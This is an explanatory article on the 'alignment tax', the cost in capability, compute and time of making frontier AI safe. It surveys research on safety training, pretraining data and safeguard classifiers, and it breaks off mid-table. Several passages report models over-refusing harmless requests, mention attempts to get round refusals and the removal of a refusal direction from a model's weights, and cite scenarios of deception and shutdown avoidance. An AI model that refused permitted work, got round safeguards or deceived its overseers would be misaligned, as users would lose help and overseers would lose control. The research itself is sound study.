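# The alignment tax: what it costs to make frontier AI safe, and whether safety work can keep pace

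## What the alignment tax is and where it falls in building a model

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with an otherwise similar system whose developer skipped that work. An aligned system is usually understood as one that tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Aligning a system can take researchers' time, chips and money, and it can delay the release or leave the model worse at something its users wanted. According to the entry on LessWrong, a forum that has carried much of the early writing on AI safety, the tax metaphor can mislead because the costs are not only financial.

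The size of the alignment tax matters because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, must choose to accept it while competing for customers. They will probably take a precaution without much argument if the tax is small, but they may skip it if the tax is large.

### From development time to a tax

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the name. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle most intellectual work. The projects have the same ideas about how to make AI capable, and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed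 that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time (calendar time for work in which one step has to wait for another) or two more years, whichever is less. The careful project would then take at least three years if the reckless one took two, and at least twelve if it took ten.

Yudkowsky's case, published on the explanatory website Arbital, relies on comparisons with other engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs extraordinary checking beforehand. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects through multiple reviews and careful lines of approval, at 100 times the cost per line. Yudkowsky listed similar burdens for an AI project, including extra components for monitoring, longer tests, and people who must approve every major action and so limit the pace. The team would also have to rule out some quick solutions because it could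 not see inside them well enough to trust them. This is a judgement about a kind of system that nobody had built. It also assumes that intelligence does not bring good values with it, and a reader who rejects that premise has little reason to accept the 50% figure.

The phrase came two years later, in a talk that Wiktionary traces to the computer scientist Paul Christiano in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky, described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He defined the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", which is broader than Yudkowsky's claim about time alone. The talk's main slide, which Christiano posted in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divides the work of making AI go well into making it competent, making it aligned and coping with its effects. The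 researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment that the tax appears only under alignment, but expected coping with AI's effects to need extra work too.

Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it requires willingness from companies and governments, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry suggests building by persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate so that all of them pay. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, or by finding less demanding ways to align the kinds developers already use. The two strategies partly substitute for each other, since a lower tax requires less willingness to pay.

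If there is no alignment tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other extreme, which LessWrong's entry labels "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so only unaligned AI works. AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?* introduces the subject with the same two extremes. Most real cases should lie between them. However, *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes that "no tax" is the best available outcome, since safety work might make a model more useful.

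### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, split the cost into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post written when ChatGPT was new. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs on some capability than the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release.

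Leike's figures for the second and third come from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by using human ratings to train the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. His rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. The percentage would therefore shrink as models grow if alignment teams stayed the same size, but Leike pointed out that a more expensive model also justifies a larger team.

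The time tax came from steps that had to be done in order: collecting prompts and demonstrations, training on them, collecting comparisons between answers, training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, training the first model against those predictions, and evaluating the result. For GPT-3, this took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to get a fairly good model in three months. Leike warned against assuming that this saving would last, because the process stops working once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

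Leike proposed converting the performance tax into compute. A developer can often recover lost quality with more inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, by having the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to raise its performance from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. If it needs to produce two answers each time instead of one, with the better one kept, inference compute doubles and the tax is 100%.

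Leike's second example contains a slip. The aligned model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks and one answer on the rest. That averages 1.3 answers per task, so the tax is 30%. Leike multiplied four by 10% and got 40%, which includes the answer that the unaligned model would also have to produce. The same method would give 200% for the first example.

Converting a small loss of score into extra inference can make the loss look larger, or at least more concrete. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of problems before alignment and 55% after. If a second attempt is independent of the first, and the developer can recognise a correct solution, a second attempt on about a fifth of the problems restores the 60%. The five-point loss then corresponds to a tax of roughly 20%. In practice, the attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a problem once tends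 to fail it again, and checking the solutions takes additional resources. Where alignment has removed an ability entirely, or the model always refuses, extra inference cannot recover the lost score.

Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) makes a similar division, sorting competitiveness into performance, cost and date, meaning how soon a system exists. Leike's time-to-deployment tax hurts date competitiveness, and the development tax hurts cost competitiveness. The performance tax also hurts cost competitiveness if a developer makes up the loss with extra inference, because Kokotajlo counts the cost of operating a system as well as building it. The main difference is that Leike compares an aligned model with the same model without alignment, whereas Kokotajlo compares a system with its competitors.

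Which kind of tax matters most depends on how the race between AI projects unfolds. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to pass a certain threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days behind its rival would lose, even if its system were twice as capable and half as expensive. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy gradually over decades. A 100-day delay would hardly matter then, but a lasting handicap in cost or performance could.

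### The stages of building a model

Developers build a model in stages, and the same precaution can cost far more at one stage than at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing when the model is used.

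**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast body of data. A developer can make the model safer at this stage by removing or adding data. This creates a development tax, because someone must prepare the data, and possibly a performance tax, if the change deletes or crowds out something useful. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, at about 1% of the training data. On test questions that offered a good and a bad course of action, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, while average scores on seven capability benchmarks dropped by at most four percentage points. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, a type of AI processor, but that figure covers training the whole model. A developer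 who was going to train one anyway would need roughly 1% more training, a couple of hundred chip-hours at this scale, and would have to produce the documents. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could try the method without starting again.

After pretraining, a model goes through **post-training**, which shapes its behaviour and skills. Safety training happens here, alongside training for helpfulness, coding and reasoning. All three taxes can arise, because developers must gather examples and ratings, the steps take time, and the model may lose some ability or start to refuse reasonable requests. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares how often models refuse sensitive questions and benign ones. Among models trained to follow instructions, the rates were 23.9% and 12.4%. In two families of open models, the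 gap widened with each step, from imitating good answers, to learning from pairs of better and worse ones, to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The paper calls this gap a safety tax, but that uses the term loosely. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but the model may still hold the knowledge, and in some cases the developer wanted the refusal.

**Testing.** Before release, the developer looks for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. This is mainly a development tax, plus a delay if the release waits for the results. Anthropic reported that the alignment assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model drew on many hundreds of hours of expert time. Experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, from a much larger set generated by automated tests. Even a thousand hours is only about half a year's work for one person. The salaries are tiny compared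 with the cost of the model, so the main limit at this stage may be the number of people who can do the work.

**Use inside the developer.** Staff usually start working with a new model before the public does, so delaying their access imposes a time-to-deployment tax on the developer's own productivity. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as evaluations made during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour window before the model could work in agentic tools, which let it take actions on the company's systems. A team from several departments used that window to run about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. The delay was a very small tax, but the protection was also limited, because the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic still judged the check worth repeating.

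**Deployment.** When the model goes on sale, the developer can add safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers. These take compute to run and sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic released one model in two forms for this reason. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. A biologist doing legitimate work could therefore face a performance tax with Fable 5 that a partner using Mythos 5 would not.

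### Why the baseline matters

Any figure for a performance tax is a difference between two systems, and researchers disagree about what the second system should be.

One possible baseline is the raw pretrained model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus its score after safety training. This definition is clear, but a pretrained model only continues text and is awkward to use, so post-training often makes it far more useful while lowering some of its scores. OpenAI saw InstructGPT do worse than GPT-3 on some benchmarks for question answering and translation, which is a positive tax. But Leike reports that human evaluators on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, so the tax measured by their preferences was strongly negative.

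A narrower comparison starts from a model that is already helpful and has had no safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) takes this approach for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The tax is the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model just before safety training, and there is no tax if performance holds steady or rises. A large developer can also build such a baseline on purpose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its makers removed safety-related queries and refusals from the post-training data, then trained the model to answer every query.

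Outside researchers seldom have a model like that, so some work backwards from a finished one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) takes four openly available models and alters their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to remove a single internal direction linked to refusing. The altered model serves as the baseline, an imperfect substitute for a model without safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers have traced some refusals to particular components of a model, but that this does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Removing the refusals may therefore leave other losses from safety training in place, and altering the weights may itself damage the model. Either would lower the baseline's score and make the tax look smaller than it is.

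Customers also compare a model with competing products. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike suggested this may be a case of a performance tax reducing market share, but acknowledged that the products differed in several other ways.

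The size of the tax depends on which model the finished one is compared with. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50 on a test of usefulness, its helpful version without safety training scores 72, the finished model scores 70 and a rival's product scores 75. The tax is minus 20 points against the pretrained model, 2 against the helpful version and 5 against the rival's product. Only the 2-point difference measures how much usefulness the model lost to safety training. The 5-point difference may be a better guide to what the developer will do, but 3 of those points have nothing to do with safety. If the rival had scored 65, the developer could have accepted the 2-point loss and kept its lead.

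Measuring the tax in money and time raises the same difficulty. Leike's figure of 5% to 20% for InstructGPT includes work that made the model pleasant to use and easy to sell, and OpenAI would have wanted much of that work even without considering safety. Studies also differ in what they count as a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety, user preference and task usefulness together, and warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

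### Four premises

The fear that safety work will fall behind rests on four premises: making a model safe is costly, capability grows fast, the number of people who work on safety grows slowly, and competition discourages developers from spending on safety.

All four can be true while the conclusion is false, because the conclusion depends on their sizes. Let W be the safety work, in person-years, that each new generation of models needs before its developer can reasonably judge it safe enough. Let S be the number of people doing that work, G the years between generations, and D the extra delay, also in years, that the developer will accept. Safety work falls behind when

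W ÷ S > G + D.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100 safety staff, builds a new generation of models every year and will tolerate a three-month delay. If each generation needs 140 person-years of safety work, the staff need 1.4 years but have only 1.25, so they fall almost two months further behind with each generation. With the other numbers unchanged, they would keep up if better methods cut the work to 120 person-years, if the developer hired 20 more people, if generations arrived every 15 months, or if the developer accepted a six-month delay. Even with the better methods, safety would still take a lot of work, at 120 person-years a generation, but it would no longer fall behind.

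The inequality overstates the benefit of hiring because it assumes that people can divide the work among themselves. Yudkowsky's argument was about serial time, and when one experiment has to finish before the next can start, doubling the staff does not halve the wait. The inequality also treats W as fixed, but Leike expected existing techniques to fail on more capable models, which would raise W. AI systems that do safety research would have the opposite effect, and Leike thought a high performance tax could be acceptable for such systems because they don't need to win customers.

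Competition affects the tax mostly through D. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily. A developer without competitors would still have an incentive to keep the tax low, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk.

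Customers might come to push in the opposite direction. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* grants some truth to the view that safety will take care of itself because people who rely on AI for critical work will pay for a system they can trust. But it objects that markets and technical safety work both take time to adapt, and AI moves faster than either. If buyers begin to insist on safety only after several generations of models have been released, D rises too late for the systems already in use.

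## Experiments on what safety training costs in capability

Researchers can measure a performance tax by testing a model, training it to be safer and then repeating the tests. Results range from a slight gain to a loss of two-thirds of a model's average score. Much of the difference comes from the training method, so no single figure describes the tax.

### Early results

The lightest form of alignment is a prompt, which requires no training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared models' test scores with and without a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt lowered scores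 slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

OpenAI saw larger losses when it made InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with GPT-3 on standard language tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The largest model's score on SQuADv2, a reading test, fell from 69.75 to 51.95, and its score for translating French into English fell from 39.93 to 26.58. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the human-feedback stage reversed most of these losses, raising the reading score to 69.93 and the translation score to 36.76.

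This repair doubled the length of the stage, but the final model's training run needed only about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not work as well, even at 100 times the usual strength. On DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, the score without worked examples in the prompt had fallen from 27.53 to 13.08, and the repair raised it only to 15.23. The repair also reduced one of the gains. The share of answers on the TruthfulQA test that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 69%, compared with 25% for GPT-3.

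In a 2022 paper quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Anthropic trained models on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues also studied what models lose when they learn from human feedback, and looked at model merging as a remedy, according to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Merging averages a model's weights from before and after the training, which tends to give a compromise between the two models. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, merging recovered 4.4 of the 7 points that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had lost in instruction following through safety training. However, the model's score for resisting harmful requests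 dropped from 90 to 67.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have shown much heavier losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions. They then trained it for safety on two datasets separately, each time making five passes through 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. Responses in the DirectRefusal dataset have a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning from a DeepSeek model.

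They tested reasoning with two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME24 and MATH500, and a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA. They tested safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions and having another model judge how many of the answers were harmful.

| Model | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
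| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Reasoning training had made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. Training with DirectRefusal eliminated nearly all of these answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The development tax was negligible in both cases, since training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips.

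Two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and LIMO, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost 1 point and LIMO lost 8. SafeChain didn't make LIMO any safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the safety data contained only harmful questions. It included no mathematics to maintain the model's reasoning and no harmless questions to teach it when to answer. The experiment does show that a small amount of careless safety training can badly damage a model.

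The DeepSeek model may have lost little because SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related model. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) by asking the model to reword the safety examples before training it on them. When a rewording was too long or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

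Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the smaller s1.1-7B's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded examples lowered it only to 48.7%. The average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the reworded ones. Rewording a second dataset, R1-ACT, doubled the reasoning score after training, from 21.1% to 42.3%, without reducing safety. Rewording a third, STAR-1, raised the reasoning score by only 3.4 points. Training on the reworded data still lowered reasoning scores by between 9 and 16 points, so unfamiliar wording seems to explain much of the loss but not all of it.

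Some of that loss may be misplaced refusal rather than damaged reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models relied on stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question", and they think this is why the models' answers to mathematics problems looked so unlike the original model's. Teaching a model to refuse is apparently much easier than teaching it when to refuse. In the same study, training on ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the average safety score to between 88% and 98%, but the same models answered only 30% to 52% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, all of which the original model had answered.

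Xie and colleagues found no tax in one run, in which they trained a small add-on to the model instead of changing all its weights, a method related to LoRA. With the reworded examples, the average safety score reached 98.7% and the reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. This approach may not work in general. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that when Meta's Llama3.1-8B went through two stages of safety training, LoRA did more damage than training all the weights. The model's score for following instructions fell from 67 to 17 with LoRA and to 43 when all the weights were trained.

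### When gradients conflict

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* attributes part of the tax to interference between gradients. A model's loss measures its error on a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Because the same weights are used for many tasks, a step that reduces error on safety examples may increase error on other tasks.

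The tax is a drop in general test scores, but the scores are hard to use directly in training because they usually do not change smoothly as the weights change. The method therefore uses the loss on a small set of examples of general ability instead of the scores.

Let s be the gradient of the safety loss, r the gradient of the general loss, and η the step size. An ordinary safety step changes the weights by −ηs. For a small step, the general loss changes by about −η(s · r), where s · r is the sum of the products of the matching entries of s and r. If s · r is negative, the step makes the model worse at the general examples.

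The remedy is to replace s with a direction p that leaves the general loss unchanged, which requires p · r = 0. Subtracting some multiple c of r from s gives p = s − cr. Then p · r = s · r − c(r · r), which equals zero when c = (s · r) ÷ (r · r). The corrected direction is

p = s − [(s · r) ÷ (r · r)] r

This is called a projection. Among all directions that leave the general loss unchanged, it is the one that reduces the safety loss fastest.

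For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with s = (−3, 1) and r = (2, 1). Then s · r = −6 + 1 = −5 and r · r = 4 + 1 = 5, so c = −1 and p = (−3, 1) + (2, 1) = (−1, 2). With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary step lowers the safety loss by about 0.10 but raises the general loss by 0.05. The projected step leaves the general loss unchanged, because (−1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 0, but lowers the safety loss by 0.05, half as much as the ordinary step.

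A real model has billions of weights and many abilities to protect. In the main experiments, the researchers computed one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from a couple of hundred examples, and removed the parts of s that lay along either. They recalculated both gradients every few steps because the directions to protect shift as the weights change. In one test without this recalculation, the method no longer protected the model's score on short factual questions.

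They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. In the safety training, the models first imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. The makers of both models had already trained them to follow instructions, so the experiment measures how much capability the models lose from additional safety training. The general average in the table covers six tests, including the two in the last columns, and the safety average covers four.

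| Model | General average | Safety average | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 56.9 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 51.8 | 88.4 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with projection | 55.0 | 87.8 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 49.3 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ordinary safety training | 43.1 | 79.7 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
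| Llama3.1-8B, with projection | 47.9 | 80.0 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Projection cut the tax from about 5 points to 2 for Qwen and from about 6 to 1.4 for Llama, with almost no change in average safety. Qwen regained nearly all its ability to follow instructions but lost more knowledge than it did under ordinary safety training. The paper summarizes its results with an "average gain", which rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen, but this figure also includes improvements in safety, so it does not measure the tax.

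Projection also lengthens training, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in a test of the first stage alone. Mixing in general data, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, took 4 hours 5 minutes. A developer who uses projection therefore accepts a higher development tax to lower the performance tax, though safety training is short compared with pretraining.

Removing everything that lies along r also blocks steps that would improve general ability. If s were (3, −1), s · r would be +5 and the ordinary step would reduce both losses, but the method would still remove the part of s that lies along r. *SAVeR²* avoids this by changing s only when the two gradients conflict. It also trains the model on mathematics, coding and safety together, and favours the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

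*SAVeR²* includes the largest model in any of these experiments, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On a test built to measure whether a model's reasoning correctly identifies the risk, it did so in 38% of responses before safety training and 73% after. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, which is a small tax, but MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and the main results include no mathematics or coding scores for the model at this size.

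The smaller models went through more tests. A 7-billion-parameter model's average general score fell from 65.5 to 64.8, but its score on one of the two coding tests fell by 6 points. The model refused about 5% of harmless requests before safety training and 48% afterward. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%. *SAVeR²* claims to eliminate the safety tax on reasoning, but the model would still be less useful to someone whose reasonable request it refused. The projection seems to have contributed little. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on the same coding test.

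### Changing the pretraining data

Developers can also try to make a model safer before it acquires most of its abilities. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the data. They trained the third and fourth on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for the third version and well in those for the fourth.

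The good examples cut the share of bad choices in the test scenarios from 45% to 9%, while filtering out discussion of AI cut it only to 31%. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%. The good examples also cut bad choices from 40% to 6% in scenarios from textbooks that the synthetic documents had not covered. All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one that had seen ordinary text.

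Filtering lowered the average score on general tests by about 1 point, while adding good examples throughout training lowered it by 4. Tice and colleagues describe the 4 points as a minimal tax, but scores fell by 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, one about science and one about everyday physical situations. Adding the good examples only near the end of training avoided most of the loss on the science test, but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. It is hard to know how much of this is real, because each version was trained only once and some differences may be chance. The ordinary text also had an advantage, because its makers had tuned it using several of the same tests.

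The method can take very little compute. In one variation, Tice and colleagues trained a pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic, which added about 0.2% to the training. After post-training, this model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples from the start. However, training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more widely, and good examples in pretraining did not prevent this.

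Filtering can also be used to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work, including a study by O'Brien and colleagues, in which rigorous filtering left models without knowledge of the technical topics it targeted. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot explain it from memory, even if someone bypasses its refusals.

A rough calculation suggests that filtering needs little compute. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a trained model takes about two. Running a 100-million-parameter classifier over the entire training set of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would therefore add about 0.5% to the training compute. If a keyword list first ruled out 90% of the documents, the classifier would add about 0.05%. The percentage should be smaller for larger models, unless recognising dangerous text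 requires a larger classifier.

The lost knowledge is probably the more serious drawback. A model's score on a general benchmark may barely drop when it lacks one specialist subject, but a scientist in that field would find it much less useful. Filtering can also remove text that helps with safety. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on some toxic text learn to recognise it, and so become safer after post-training. Their own filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems making high-stakes decisions, and it behaved worse than the model trained on many good examples.

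### The case for a negative tax

If safety training made models more capable, developers would have a selfish reason to do it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that learning from human feedback is already an example. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment technique, but every leading company adopted it, including some that seem to care little about catastrophic risk, because a model without it could not compete. OpenAI's results for InstructGPT support the claim that this training makes models more useful. Ouyang and colleagues report that human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

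The essay proposes looking for techniques that improve both safety and capability, so that a company pursuing the most capable model would choose them anyway. Such a company would have no reason to adopt a technique that left capability unchanged. The essay does not claim that all alignment work improves capability.

One reader of the essay objected that human feedback usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness. If raters cared only about helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and it would not refuse requests. On this view, the gain from helpfulness training masks a loss of usefulness from harmlessness training. Whether the tax looks negative therefore depends on whether the model is compared with one that had no human feedback or one trained only to be helpful.

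*SAVeR²* has a similar problem. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4, but the training included mathematics and coding as well as safety. Practice in those subjects, rather than a negative tax, could explain the gain.

Another reader raised a second objection, that alignment work might make today's models more useful on average while a safe system powerful enough to transform the world remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A third reader argued that human feedback makes the situation worse. It teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which may hide problems researchers would otherwise have found. The reader added that it also makes AI more profitable, which encourages companies to build more of it.

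The essay agreed that learning from human feedback is imperfect and probably will not work for much more capable systems. But it argued that without such techniques, a leading model would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax, and that such misuse could itself be catastrophic.

The evidence for a negative tax is good when training aims to produce a helpful assistant, but much weaker when it aims to prevent catastrophe. Of the experiments described here, the one by Tice and colleagues comes closest to testing the second aim, since its scenarios involve deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. It found a small loss of capability rather than a gain.

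### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used open models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and larger models may lose less capability. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal. On the three reasoning tests used for both models, the smaller one lost an average of 47 points and the larger one lost 26. The larger model's loss was still large, so increasing model size does not solve the problem by itself.

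Frontier developers also train their models differently, and are unlikely to rely on a thousand refusals alone. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful and harmless while continuing to refine its reasoning. Developers with large teams can try many mixtures of data and keep the one that does the least damage, so the worst results from small experiments probably overstate how much capability frontier models lose.

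The exact figures are also uncertain. Two groups, Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same settings, but one reported a MATH500 score of 48.8% afterwards and the other 74.4%. Some of the tests are very small. AIME24 has 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. GPQA has 198, and a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If a test this small shows a tax of 1 or 2 points, the true tax could easily be zero. Few researchers check for this. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

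Capability losses are also hard to measure in frontier models because many standard tests can no longer tell the best ones apart. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, with the top models' scores bunched together. A frontier model could lose some of its ability on the hardest problems and keep the same score on an easier test. If it saw the test questions during training, it could also remember answers that it can no longer work out.

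Short tests may miss losses that matter in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90% of such tasks. If safety training reduces its reliability to 99.5% a step, it will finish only about 61%. A benchmark of single questions would show a drop of only 0.4 points, which is easy to overlook. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the effect should usually be smaller, but none of these experiments measured it.

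Most of the safety scores record whether a model refuses harmful requests, and ten training examples were enough to score well on that. Such a score is weak evidence of whether a capable model would deceive its developer or sabotage its work. Tice and colleagues asked about deception, but only through multiple-choice questions, because their models were too weak for long tasks or tool use. Making a frontier model trustworthy in those situations could reduce its capability much more than teaching a small model to refuse does.

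## What testing, safeguards and monitoring cost around the model

A developer can work on safety without changing the model, by filtering requests and answers, having a second model monitor the first, and testing the system before release. Filters and monitors cost money each time someone uses the model, so a developer that serves billions of requests has a strong reason to make them cheap. Testing mostly takes time, at a point when the developer already has a model to sell.

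### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has measured the overhead of one safeguard twice, about a year apart. The safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller models that judge whether a conversation gives someone dangerous help, chiefly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model wrote them. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safety training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

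Those costs belong to a version that guarded only against chemical weapons. In the most demanding test of protection, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, which refused many more requests. The low cost and the strongest evidence of protection therefore came from different systems.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the protection and then worked to reduce the compute it needed. They began with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. It protected better than the 2025 design but took 50% more compute. Next they added a less compute-intensive classifier that screened every conversation and passed about a tenth of them to the exchange classifier. Finally they replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model has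 already computed while writing its answer. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the harmful test questions.

| Design | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
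|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
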